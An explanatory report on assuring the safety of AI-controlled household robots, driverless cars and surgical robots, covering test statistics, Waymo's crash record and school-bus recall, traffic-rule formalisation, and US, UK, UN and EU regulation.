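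The manufacturer could try to show that falls are rare. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trips without a fall would support a claim that the robot falls at most once in 10,000 trips. At two minutes a trip, that takes 1,000 hours, which is practical for a small group of robots. But if 100,000 households each used the robot to carry one hot pan a day, one fall in 10,000 trips would mean ten falls a day. If a toddler were within reach on one trip in 50, a robot would fall near a toddler with a hot pan about every five days. Showing that this would happen at most once in ten years would take roughly 22 million trips without a fall.

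Spilling needs its own test, because a robot can stay upright and still spill oil from the pan. The IEEE group's proposed load test records falls and stability but not spills. Testers could also measure spills by filling the pan with coloured water and recording where the drops land during normal walking and after a sudden stop. ISO 25785-1 would not resolve this even for a workplace, because its draft excludes loads that can be dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids.

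The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on extreme temperatures under emissions, alongside noise and radiation. This placement suggests that the clause mainly concerns heat from the robot itself, such as a motor casing too hot to touch. The draft also refers to an existing method for judging burns from hot surfaces, which could help a manufacturer decide when a pan is too hot to carry near a child.

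A VLA may be unable to detect from a camera image whether a pan is hot. A contact temperature sensor in the gripper can measure the handle, but the handle may stay cool while the oil is at 180 degrees. An infrared sensor can measure the pan without touching it, although shiny metal can give a falsely low reading. Using both sensors, and treating any pan recently on the hob as hot, would be safer than relying on the VLA.

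Deciding where to put the pan is harder to reduce to a measurement. The manufacturer could allow only the back of the hob and a few high worktops, and have a conventional controller enforce those positions. But the toddler could still reach the pan if someone moved a chair beside the worktop. Testers could include a chair in their trials, but no standard specifies how many such changes to try or what failure rate is acceptable.

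For now, the manufacturer should exclude handling hot liquids from the robot's operational domain in homes with small children and leave that job to an adult. The temperature sensors would still be worth fitting, so that the robot can refuse to handle the pan even if the VLA misinterprets the request.

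## Roads: safety cases and evidence from millions of miles

Driverless cars also work among untrained people, including toddlers, and meet situations that nobody listed in advance. But their developers, unlike the makers of household robots, have a human accident rate to beat, because police have recorded crashes for decades, and a written specification in traffic law. Nobody knows how often people injure someone per hour of clearing tables. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven enough miles to show that its cars crash less often than people do. It has not yet driven enough to establish how often its cars are involved in deaths. Its cars were also illegally passing school buses, which did not show up in its crash statistics.

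### Faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, such as a brake controller that loses power. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by severity, exposure and the chance of avoidance, much as they do with the risk graph for machinery. In an ordinary car, avoiding harm usually depends on the driver braking or steering. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so more of its functions need a strict grade.

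ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though everything works as designed. For example, low sun might wash out a red light in the camera image, so that the car drives through the junction. Under the standard, the low sun is a "triggering condition". Developers who follow the standard look for such conditions, address the dangerous ones, and keep searching until the remaining risk is acceptable. They may still miss some, so they also need an argument about how much risk remains.

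UL 4600, a US standard from 2020 for vehicles without a human driver, calls for a safety case, the car industry's usual name for an assurance case. It lists many topics that the case must either cover or justify leaving out, but it sets no required mileage or driving test. It also asks developers to track whether their claims still hold once the cars are in service. For example, if a developer claims that its cars always stay stopped for school buses, it could count illegal passes per thousand encounters and set a limit. Exceeding the limit would undermine the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

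Two newer ISO documents add detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of a vehicle, including their training data, and has much in common with AMLAS. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. Neither is a full international standard yet. A developer who follows both must still decide what level of safety is sufficient.

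### The mileage argument

The obvious way to decide is to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles that would take. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the cars would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

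without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

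Almost 25 years before the RAND paper, two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had already argued that testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most critical uses. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that the RAND paper ignores them. In the same exchange, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated and says that later work has explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that developers keep changing the software, as they do with household robots.

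### What 271 million miles show

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets in the same areas. The calculation gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

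| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
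| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

The first three rows of counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts and are not Waymo's own figures. They assume that crashes happen independently and that the human rate is exactly right, so they leave out any error in the comparison.

Even so, chance cannot explain reductions of this size. Waymo's researchers used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo offers the underlying data for download.

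Rear-end crashes improved least and now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from all US operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two were equally common. Jang notes that the ratio for driverless cars would look too favourable if they braked abruptly and caused others to hit them, but found no sign of this in the data.

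*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

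Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. This differs from the IIHS figure partly because the IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo's weighting by district explains less of the difference. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo staff, reports that weighting raised the human crash rate for a San Francisco robotaxi service by over 30%. Removing a 30% increase would lower Waymo's reduction only from 90% to 87%.

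Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars cannot explain the drop in pedestrian injuries, though, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

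These results apply only to Waymo. US operators must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors.

### Deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but they do not prove that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, because the calculation requires a record without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In August 2026, after the period in the table, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Neither death is strong evidence about how well Waymo's software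 drives. But the human rate includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented, so excluding such deaths only for Waymo would bias the comparison.

The expected number of deaths is also too small for a reliable comparison. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon and colleagues give, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have one death or none about 16% of the time by chance. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

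The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since violent collisions cause both. It is weaker evidence that the software has no rare fault that would kill someone in the first crash it caused, especially if a recent update introduced the fault. Waymo's totals combine every software version since driverless service began, and the newest version has driven only a small part of the distance.

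### Turning traffic law into rules a program can check

Since 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have translated German traffic rules into temporal logic. German law tells drivers to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. A formal version needs a number for "enough":

safe gap = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the following car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the following car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 15 + 75 − 56, or about 34 metres.

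If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, the automated car breaks the following-distance rule through no fault of its own. Braking hard to restore the gap could cause a crash behind it, so the formal rule allows the car to be too close for a short period after a cut-in. Programmers have to write down each allowance of this kind, which judges and police officers make without thinking.

Rules can also conflict. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks", which rank the rules and measure how badly each possible path breaks them. The car takes the path that breaks the top rule least, and uses each lower rule only to choose among paths that tie on the rules above it.

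Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, and its driver is unloading parcels beside it. The rulebook requires the car, in order of priority, to avoid hitting anyone, stay at least a metre away from people, not cross a solid line, and keep moving. Squeezing past within the lane would break the second rule, and crossing the line would break the third. Waiting breaks only the last, so the car waits until the van leaves, however long that takes.

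Ranking "keep moving" above the rule against crossing solid lines would let the car pass the van, but it would also let the car cross solid lines to overtake slow traffic. An explicit exception is safer. Britain's Highway Code already has one, which lets drivers cross a solid line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. With this exception, the car can pass the van without breaking a rule.

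For some conflicts, traffic law has no exception that a developer could build into a self-driving car. A British driver who crosses a red light to let an ambulance through still commits an offence. The developer therefore has to choose between a car that breaks the law and one that may hold up an ambulance. It would be better for legislators to make that choice.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

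US states require drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes how these features conflicted with the requirement to stop. A Waymo would slow or stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive past it.

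The features had existed for some time without causing this problem. It began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software misclassified the car as blocking the bus. In rulebook terms, the wrong rule had probably always had priority, but this did no harm until a change elsewhere in the software brought the two rules into conflict. A developer who retested only prediction after the update could easily have missed the conflict.

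Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers traced the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had a correction that kept the features from overriding the requirement to stay stopped. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the school-bus incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and those in Atlanta documented six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle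 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Ranking the rules correctly could not have prevented this, because the car acted on a false answer. A safety case for a driverless car therefore has to include the people who advise it.

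Five human drivers passed the same school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, which may well be true. But an update can give the same fault to 3,000 cars within weeks, whereas human drivers make this mistake individually.

The crash data did not reveal the problem because the illegal passes had caused no crashes. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, the 25 passes the two school districts documented would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of producing a collision, and one collision would barely change Waymo's crash rate. The crash rate is the right measure of overall harm, but to measure compliance with a specific legal duty, the developer has to count breaches.

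Narrowing the operational domain was a simpler safeguard, since it works at once and does not depend on new software being right. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children are picked up and dropped off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a message from NHTSA. Waymo declined. But in 2026, when Waymo found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

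### Approval before driving and recalls afterwards

The United Nations adopted global rules for vehicles that drive themselves on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the main text as UN Regulation 185, which covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes. It will probably take effect in early 2027, since new UN regulations usually do so about six months after formal notification. Countries that apply the regulation approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

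The United States is outside that system, but it belongs to a separate agreement under which the UN adopted a companion text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Each country decides whether to write it into national law.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This makes sense for an open environment, since a developer could train a car to pass any fixed list of scenarios. It also gives the assessor a lot of discretion in judging whether an argument is good.

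Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act separately requires vehicles to drive legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car with an excellent crash record could therefore fail for illegally passing school buses. In 2025 the government planned to start pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

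The British standard is harder to meet than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes. If sober drivers had a death rate 41% below the average, or about 0.64 per 100 million miles, a company would need about 470 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles matched that rate. Waymo says it cannot compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

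US federal regulation works mainly after the fact. NHTSA does not approve driving software before a company uses it, but it collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can require a recall. It treats breaking traffic law as a possible safety defect even without a crash. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that the school-bus investigation would examine the system's ability to follow the relevant laws.

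California adds its own permits. Its motor vehicle department licenses the testing and deployment of driverless cars, and a second agency licenses companies to carry passengers. Police previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but since July 2026 a state law has let them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

### What the recorders keep

California requires a driverless car to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Federal rules set a format for ordinary crash recorders but do not require carmakers to fit them. The UN's draft global regulation was broader, requiring vehicles to record safety-relevant data on how the driving system performs, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

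The difference matters because an illegal pass, like a misplaced pill, does not trigger a recorder that starts only after a collision. In Austin, the evidence came from bus cameras that filmed passing cars and from Waymo's own monitoring. A recording rule for driverless cars should therefore also cover suspected traffic offences. It should cover questions to remote assistants too, because in the January case the question and its answer explain more than the sensor data do.

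### Modular software and models that give reasons

In traditional driving software, one part detects and tracks objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. Engineers can test each part separately, checking whether the software detected the bus, whether it predicted that the bus would move, and which rule made the car go. Waymo could identify the cause of its recall this way because prediction and the handling of priority vehicles were separate enough to examine.

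The British company Wayve uses an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a path. The network can learn behaviour that nobody could write as rules, and it has no fixed interfaces between parts where information could be lost. But if such a car wrongly passed a school bus, the developer might find no step labelled "blocking a priority vehicle" to correct. The developer would usually add more training examples and run the full round of tests again.

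Some newer models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), also produce a short explanation along with the planned path. Alpamayo-R1's developers trained the two to agree. Comparing them helps find errors, such as an explanation that reads "stopping for the school bus" followed by acceleration. However, agreement does not show that the explanation caused the path. Showing that requires an editing test like the one described for household robots.

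A readable design does not guarantee good driving either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, a modular open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests measure only the car's behavior, so an outside assessor could apply them equally to an end-to-end model.

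The UN rules do not make approval depend on how the software is built. Developers of modular and end-to-end systems must all provide a safety case, test results and monitoring data. A modular developer can support the case with results for each part, such as how often the software detects a school bus and whether the planner then keeps the car stopped. An end-to-end developer has to rely more on tests of the whole car and, if it has one, a separate checker. GlobalAutoRegs lists draft guidance on the credibility of simulations, which is likely to matter most for end-to-end models because so much of their evidence comes from simulation. A model's written reasons for its decisions could support a safety case, but an assessor would have little basis for accepting them in place of evidence about what the car does.

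## Clinics: patients, supervision and approved changes

Clinical robots have two safeguards that household robots lack: a trained professional usually supervises them and can take over, and regulators check higher-risk medical devices before sale. But surgical and rehabilitation robots have to touch the patient, so a filter that keeps them at a distance would not work. The patient may also be anaesthetised, weak or unable to feel pain. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the supervisor, but there is little direct evidence of how well surgeons supervise a learned policy.

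### Surgical, rehabilitation and ward robots

A surgical robot can cut, burn or tear tissue in a fraction of a second, and some of that damage is permanent. Rehabilitation robots move or support a patient's limbs. *HEalthcare Robotics' ONtology (HERON)*, a structured vocabulary for healthcare robots, treats excessive force on soft tissue, muscles and bones as the most relevant hazard for rehabilitation robots.

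When a rehabilitation robot bends a stroke patient's knee, a conventional controller can limit the angle and force, whatever a learned policy commands. But a therapist has to set those limits for each patient, because an angle that is comfortable for one patient can injure another, and a patient who has lost feeling in the leg may not object in time.

Ward robots carry linen, meals or medicines, and have much in common with household robots.

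| Robot | Example of serious harm | Usual supervisor | Main safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | Cutting the wrong tissue | A surgeon, watching throughout | IEC 80601-2-77 |
| Rehabilitation | Forcing a joint too far | A therapist, who may have other patients | IEC 80601-2-78 |
| Ward | Giving medicine to the wrong patient | A nurse, often in another room | ISO 13482, unless the robot is a medical device |

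Whether a ward robot is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. A robot intended to deliver bed sheets is not one, but a robot intended to set doses probably is.

Both IEC standards date from 2019 and add to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. The general standard requires equipment to maintain "basic safety" (freedom from unacceptable physical hazards) and "essential performance" (any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk), both in normal use and when any single part fails. A learned policy can clip the wrong duct even when every part works, so the manufacturer has to show that this is rare enough in normal use. The general standard leaves much of that to the manufacturer's own risk management.

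### From direct control to full autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 surgical robots found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023, and grades the autonomy of each on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | da Vinci, which copies the surgeon's hand movements |
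| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient, then acts under supervision | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint implants |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human help | 0 | – |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | – |

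Reviewers disagree about how to classify some robots. *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 review, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 on a six-level scale.

An autonomy level is also a poor guide to how hard a robot is to verify. A bone-milling robot follows a plan that the surgeon can inspect beforehand, whereas a learned policy chooses its movements from camera images as it goes. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a more informative approach from the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which is to identify who generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result.

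Few of the 49 cleared robots used machine learning. Manufacturers had reported it to the FDA for two, where it helped with jobs such as moving the camera and taking measurements. For three more, manufacturers advertised machine-learning features that were missing from the robots' FDA summaries.

### SRT-H and eight pig gallbladders

The best-known learned surgical policy is SRT-H, which runs on a da Vinci robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It had to clip and cut the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, which is only part of removing the organ, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

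SRT-H consists of two networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, the first processes recent endoscope images every three seconds and chooses the next of 17 steps, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces the step with a correction, such as an instruction to move one gripper to the right. The second network turns the resulting instruction into about two seconds of motion.

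The researchers trained the system on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig organs. According to their project page, *SRT-H* (2025), operators deliberately set up failures, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. In one test, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once until the first network corrected it.

The system needs these corrections because the first network chose the right step 97% of the time, which would mean about six mistakes in ten minutes, or 200 decisions. It correctly identified whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time and chose the right one 70% of the time. A bad correction does little harm if another follows three seconds later, but no later correction can undo a cut through the wrong tube.

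People still loaded the clips and swapped the tools, and SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. Organs outside the body do not bleed or move with breathing. The researchers used red dye to imitate blood in one test, but dye does not keep flowing the way blood does from a damaged vessel.

### How little eight successes prove

Eight successes in eight attempts leave room for a high failure rate. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials, but the equation behind it still works:

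(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 31%

A policy that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Counting steps instead of operations doesn't lower that figure. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 steps, which limits the failure rate to about 2.2% per step, but over 17 steps that compounds to the same 31%.

Surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. Showing that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. Even 1,000 injury-free operations on pig organs would not be enough, because patients often need this operation after gallstones have inflamed or scarred the tissue, which makes the two tubes harder to tell apart.

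### Learned policies in live animals

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy in live rabbits. A surgeon removed the appendix from four rabbits using hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. The team trained the policy on 849 of the resulting recordings, then had it control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. The policy grasped and lifted the appendix, then cut it by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing an electric current through it.

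The policy completed the operation in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Three successes in three attempts by the policy are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

In each animal, the surgeon also positioned the instruments and then pressed a key to tell the policy which of four phases to perform. The policy had control for only 15 to 34 seconds per animal. A separate network was supposed to recognise the phase, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. In earlier simulations with a similar network, that network's mistakes cut the share of successful runs from 81% to 25%. In the terms of IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the surgeon selected, the policy executed, and both the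 surgeon and conventional software monitored.

The policy could switch on the current only if its signal passed a threshold, it made the request twice in a row, the instrument's jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. These five conditions are sensible and easy to verify, but they don't establish that the jaw has closed on the appendix.

Other work uses the robot as an assistant. In Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a surgeon points to a piece of bowel, and the robot grasps it, pulls it taut and holds it. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial bowel and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. In two of the three failures on real tissue, it grasped two pieces of bowel at once. The researchers also ran it in live pigs but reported no success rate, and some grasps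 failed because the policy could not judge depth.

Two general-purpose VLAs, π0.5 and SmolVLA, failed all 20 of their trials on the artificial bowel, and SmolVLA made movements that the researchers called erratic and dangerous. The models had only 120 demonstrations to learn from, so the result doesn't rule out VLAs for this task, but it does show that success on household benchmarks carries over poorly to surgery when data are scarce.

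In 2026, surgeons remotely controlled two humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). The operations tested the hardware but not a control policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people.

### What the FDA asks for

Most surgical robots have reached the US market without much clinical evidence. In Lee and colleagues' review, 44 of the 49 robots went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data.

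Equivalence is a reasonable argument for a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements, because the surgeon makes the decisions, but it is much weaker for a policy that decides where to place a clip. Lee and colleagues also warn that a chain of small differences, each acceptable alone, can produce a device very different from the first. They note speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route.

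The FDA's advice on AI is still mostly unfinished.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Planned changes to AI-enabled devices | Final guidance, August 2025 |
| Managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime | Draft, January 2025 |
| Applications to sell surgical robots | Draft, September 2026 |
| Devices that use generative AI | Discussion paper, August 2026 |

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency intends to finish the two drafts in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even final guidance is not legally binding, though manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

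FDA's lifetime draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers transparency and includes an example "model card", a short summary of a model for the people who use it. For a surgical policy, a useful card would give the number of operations, the condition of the tissue and each type of failure. A card that reported "100% success" would mislead a surgeon unless it also said that the result came from eight operations.

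In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's reply, supports the FDA's proposal to consider both how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. These criteria would also distinguish a ward robot that fetches blankets on its own from a surgical policy that can burn tissue.

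### Approving updates in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to a device, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered updates without a new marketing application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

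Suppose a company sells a robot that clips gallbladder tubes. Its plan could allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals, provided the operation and instruments stay the same. Each new version might have to complete 300 trials without a misplaced clip, enough to support the claim that it fails at most 1% of the time under the test conditions. If a version misplaced a clip, the company could not release it under the plan.

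A plan that accepted updates on prediction error alone would have approved the most dangerous version of the policy that Yee and colleagues tested. In simulation, they compared versions that differed in how much of the image-processing network they let training change. As they let it change more, the error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

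### Plans for open-ended tasks

A change control plan assumes that the device keeps its intended use, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an insurer's summary of new guidance from an international group of regulators. The FDA takes a similar position and allows narrow exceptions, such as naming a subgroup within a patient population that it has already approved.

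This suits the clipping robot but not a ward robot that accepts any spoken request. An intended use as broad as "help patients and staff" excludes almost nothing, as with the Machinery Regulation's "defined task". If the manufacturer lists 20 tasks instead, an update that adds another probably changes the intended use and needs a new application.

The list also makes testing possible, because a company can't calculate how much testing it needs for tasks that nobody has listed. Retraining can affect any of the 20 tasks, so a careful plan would repeat all their tests after every update. At 300 trials per task, that is 6,000 trials, or 500 hours at five minutes a trial. A company with ten test robots running continuously could finish in a little over two days.

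A plan could therefore cover a general-purpose model inside the robot if the approved device performs only listed tasks and something other than the model enforces the list. It could not reasonably cover open-ended use. As with the kitchen robot, the manufacturer might still define some tasks by their limits, such as "carry any sealed item under two kilograms to a bedside table", and test a broad sample of items.

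The international guidance covers only software, so a manufacturer that plans to fit a new gripper along with the new policy may find no equivalent guidance outside the United States.

### European rules for medical robots

The Digital Omnibus gave machinery its own route to the AI requirements, but medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Parliament had wanted to move every product law on the list, including the medical ones, but the final text moved only machinery. From 2 August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the medical device rules require an outside assessor.

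If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore sell a robot with an ageing policy for years, while a competitor that retrained its policy to make it safer might have to go through the full assessment.

Under the AI Act's version of a change control plan, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But the clause refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, so it is unclear whether it covers a manufacturer that sells a frozen policy and replaces it every few months. The manufacturer of an exempt robot has had no chance to specify changes, because the robot was never assessed under the Act.

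The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 may matter more for surgical policies. It puts therapeutic devices in class III, the strictest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, as in a closed-loop system. A policy that identifies a duct and then clips it arguably fits that description. Manufacturers of class III devices generally have to run a clinical investigation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation. The proposal would also have moved medical devices onto the same route as machinery, so the 2028 arrangements may still change.

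### The surgeon as a safeguard

Current robots at levels 2 and 3 depend on a surgeon to review what they are about to do. Lee and colleagues doubt that this supervision will be enough at higher levels. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review, adds that shared control makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error.

A surgeon has to see a problem before intervening. SRT-H's written instructions provide the sort of explanation a person working beside a robot needs, because the surgeon can read the next step and object. But when the clip applier headed for both tubes, the fault was in the movement, so a surgeon who read only the instruction could have missed it. The endoscope also could not show the problem in the fourth rabbit, which was the position of the arm's joints outside the body.

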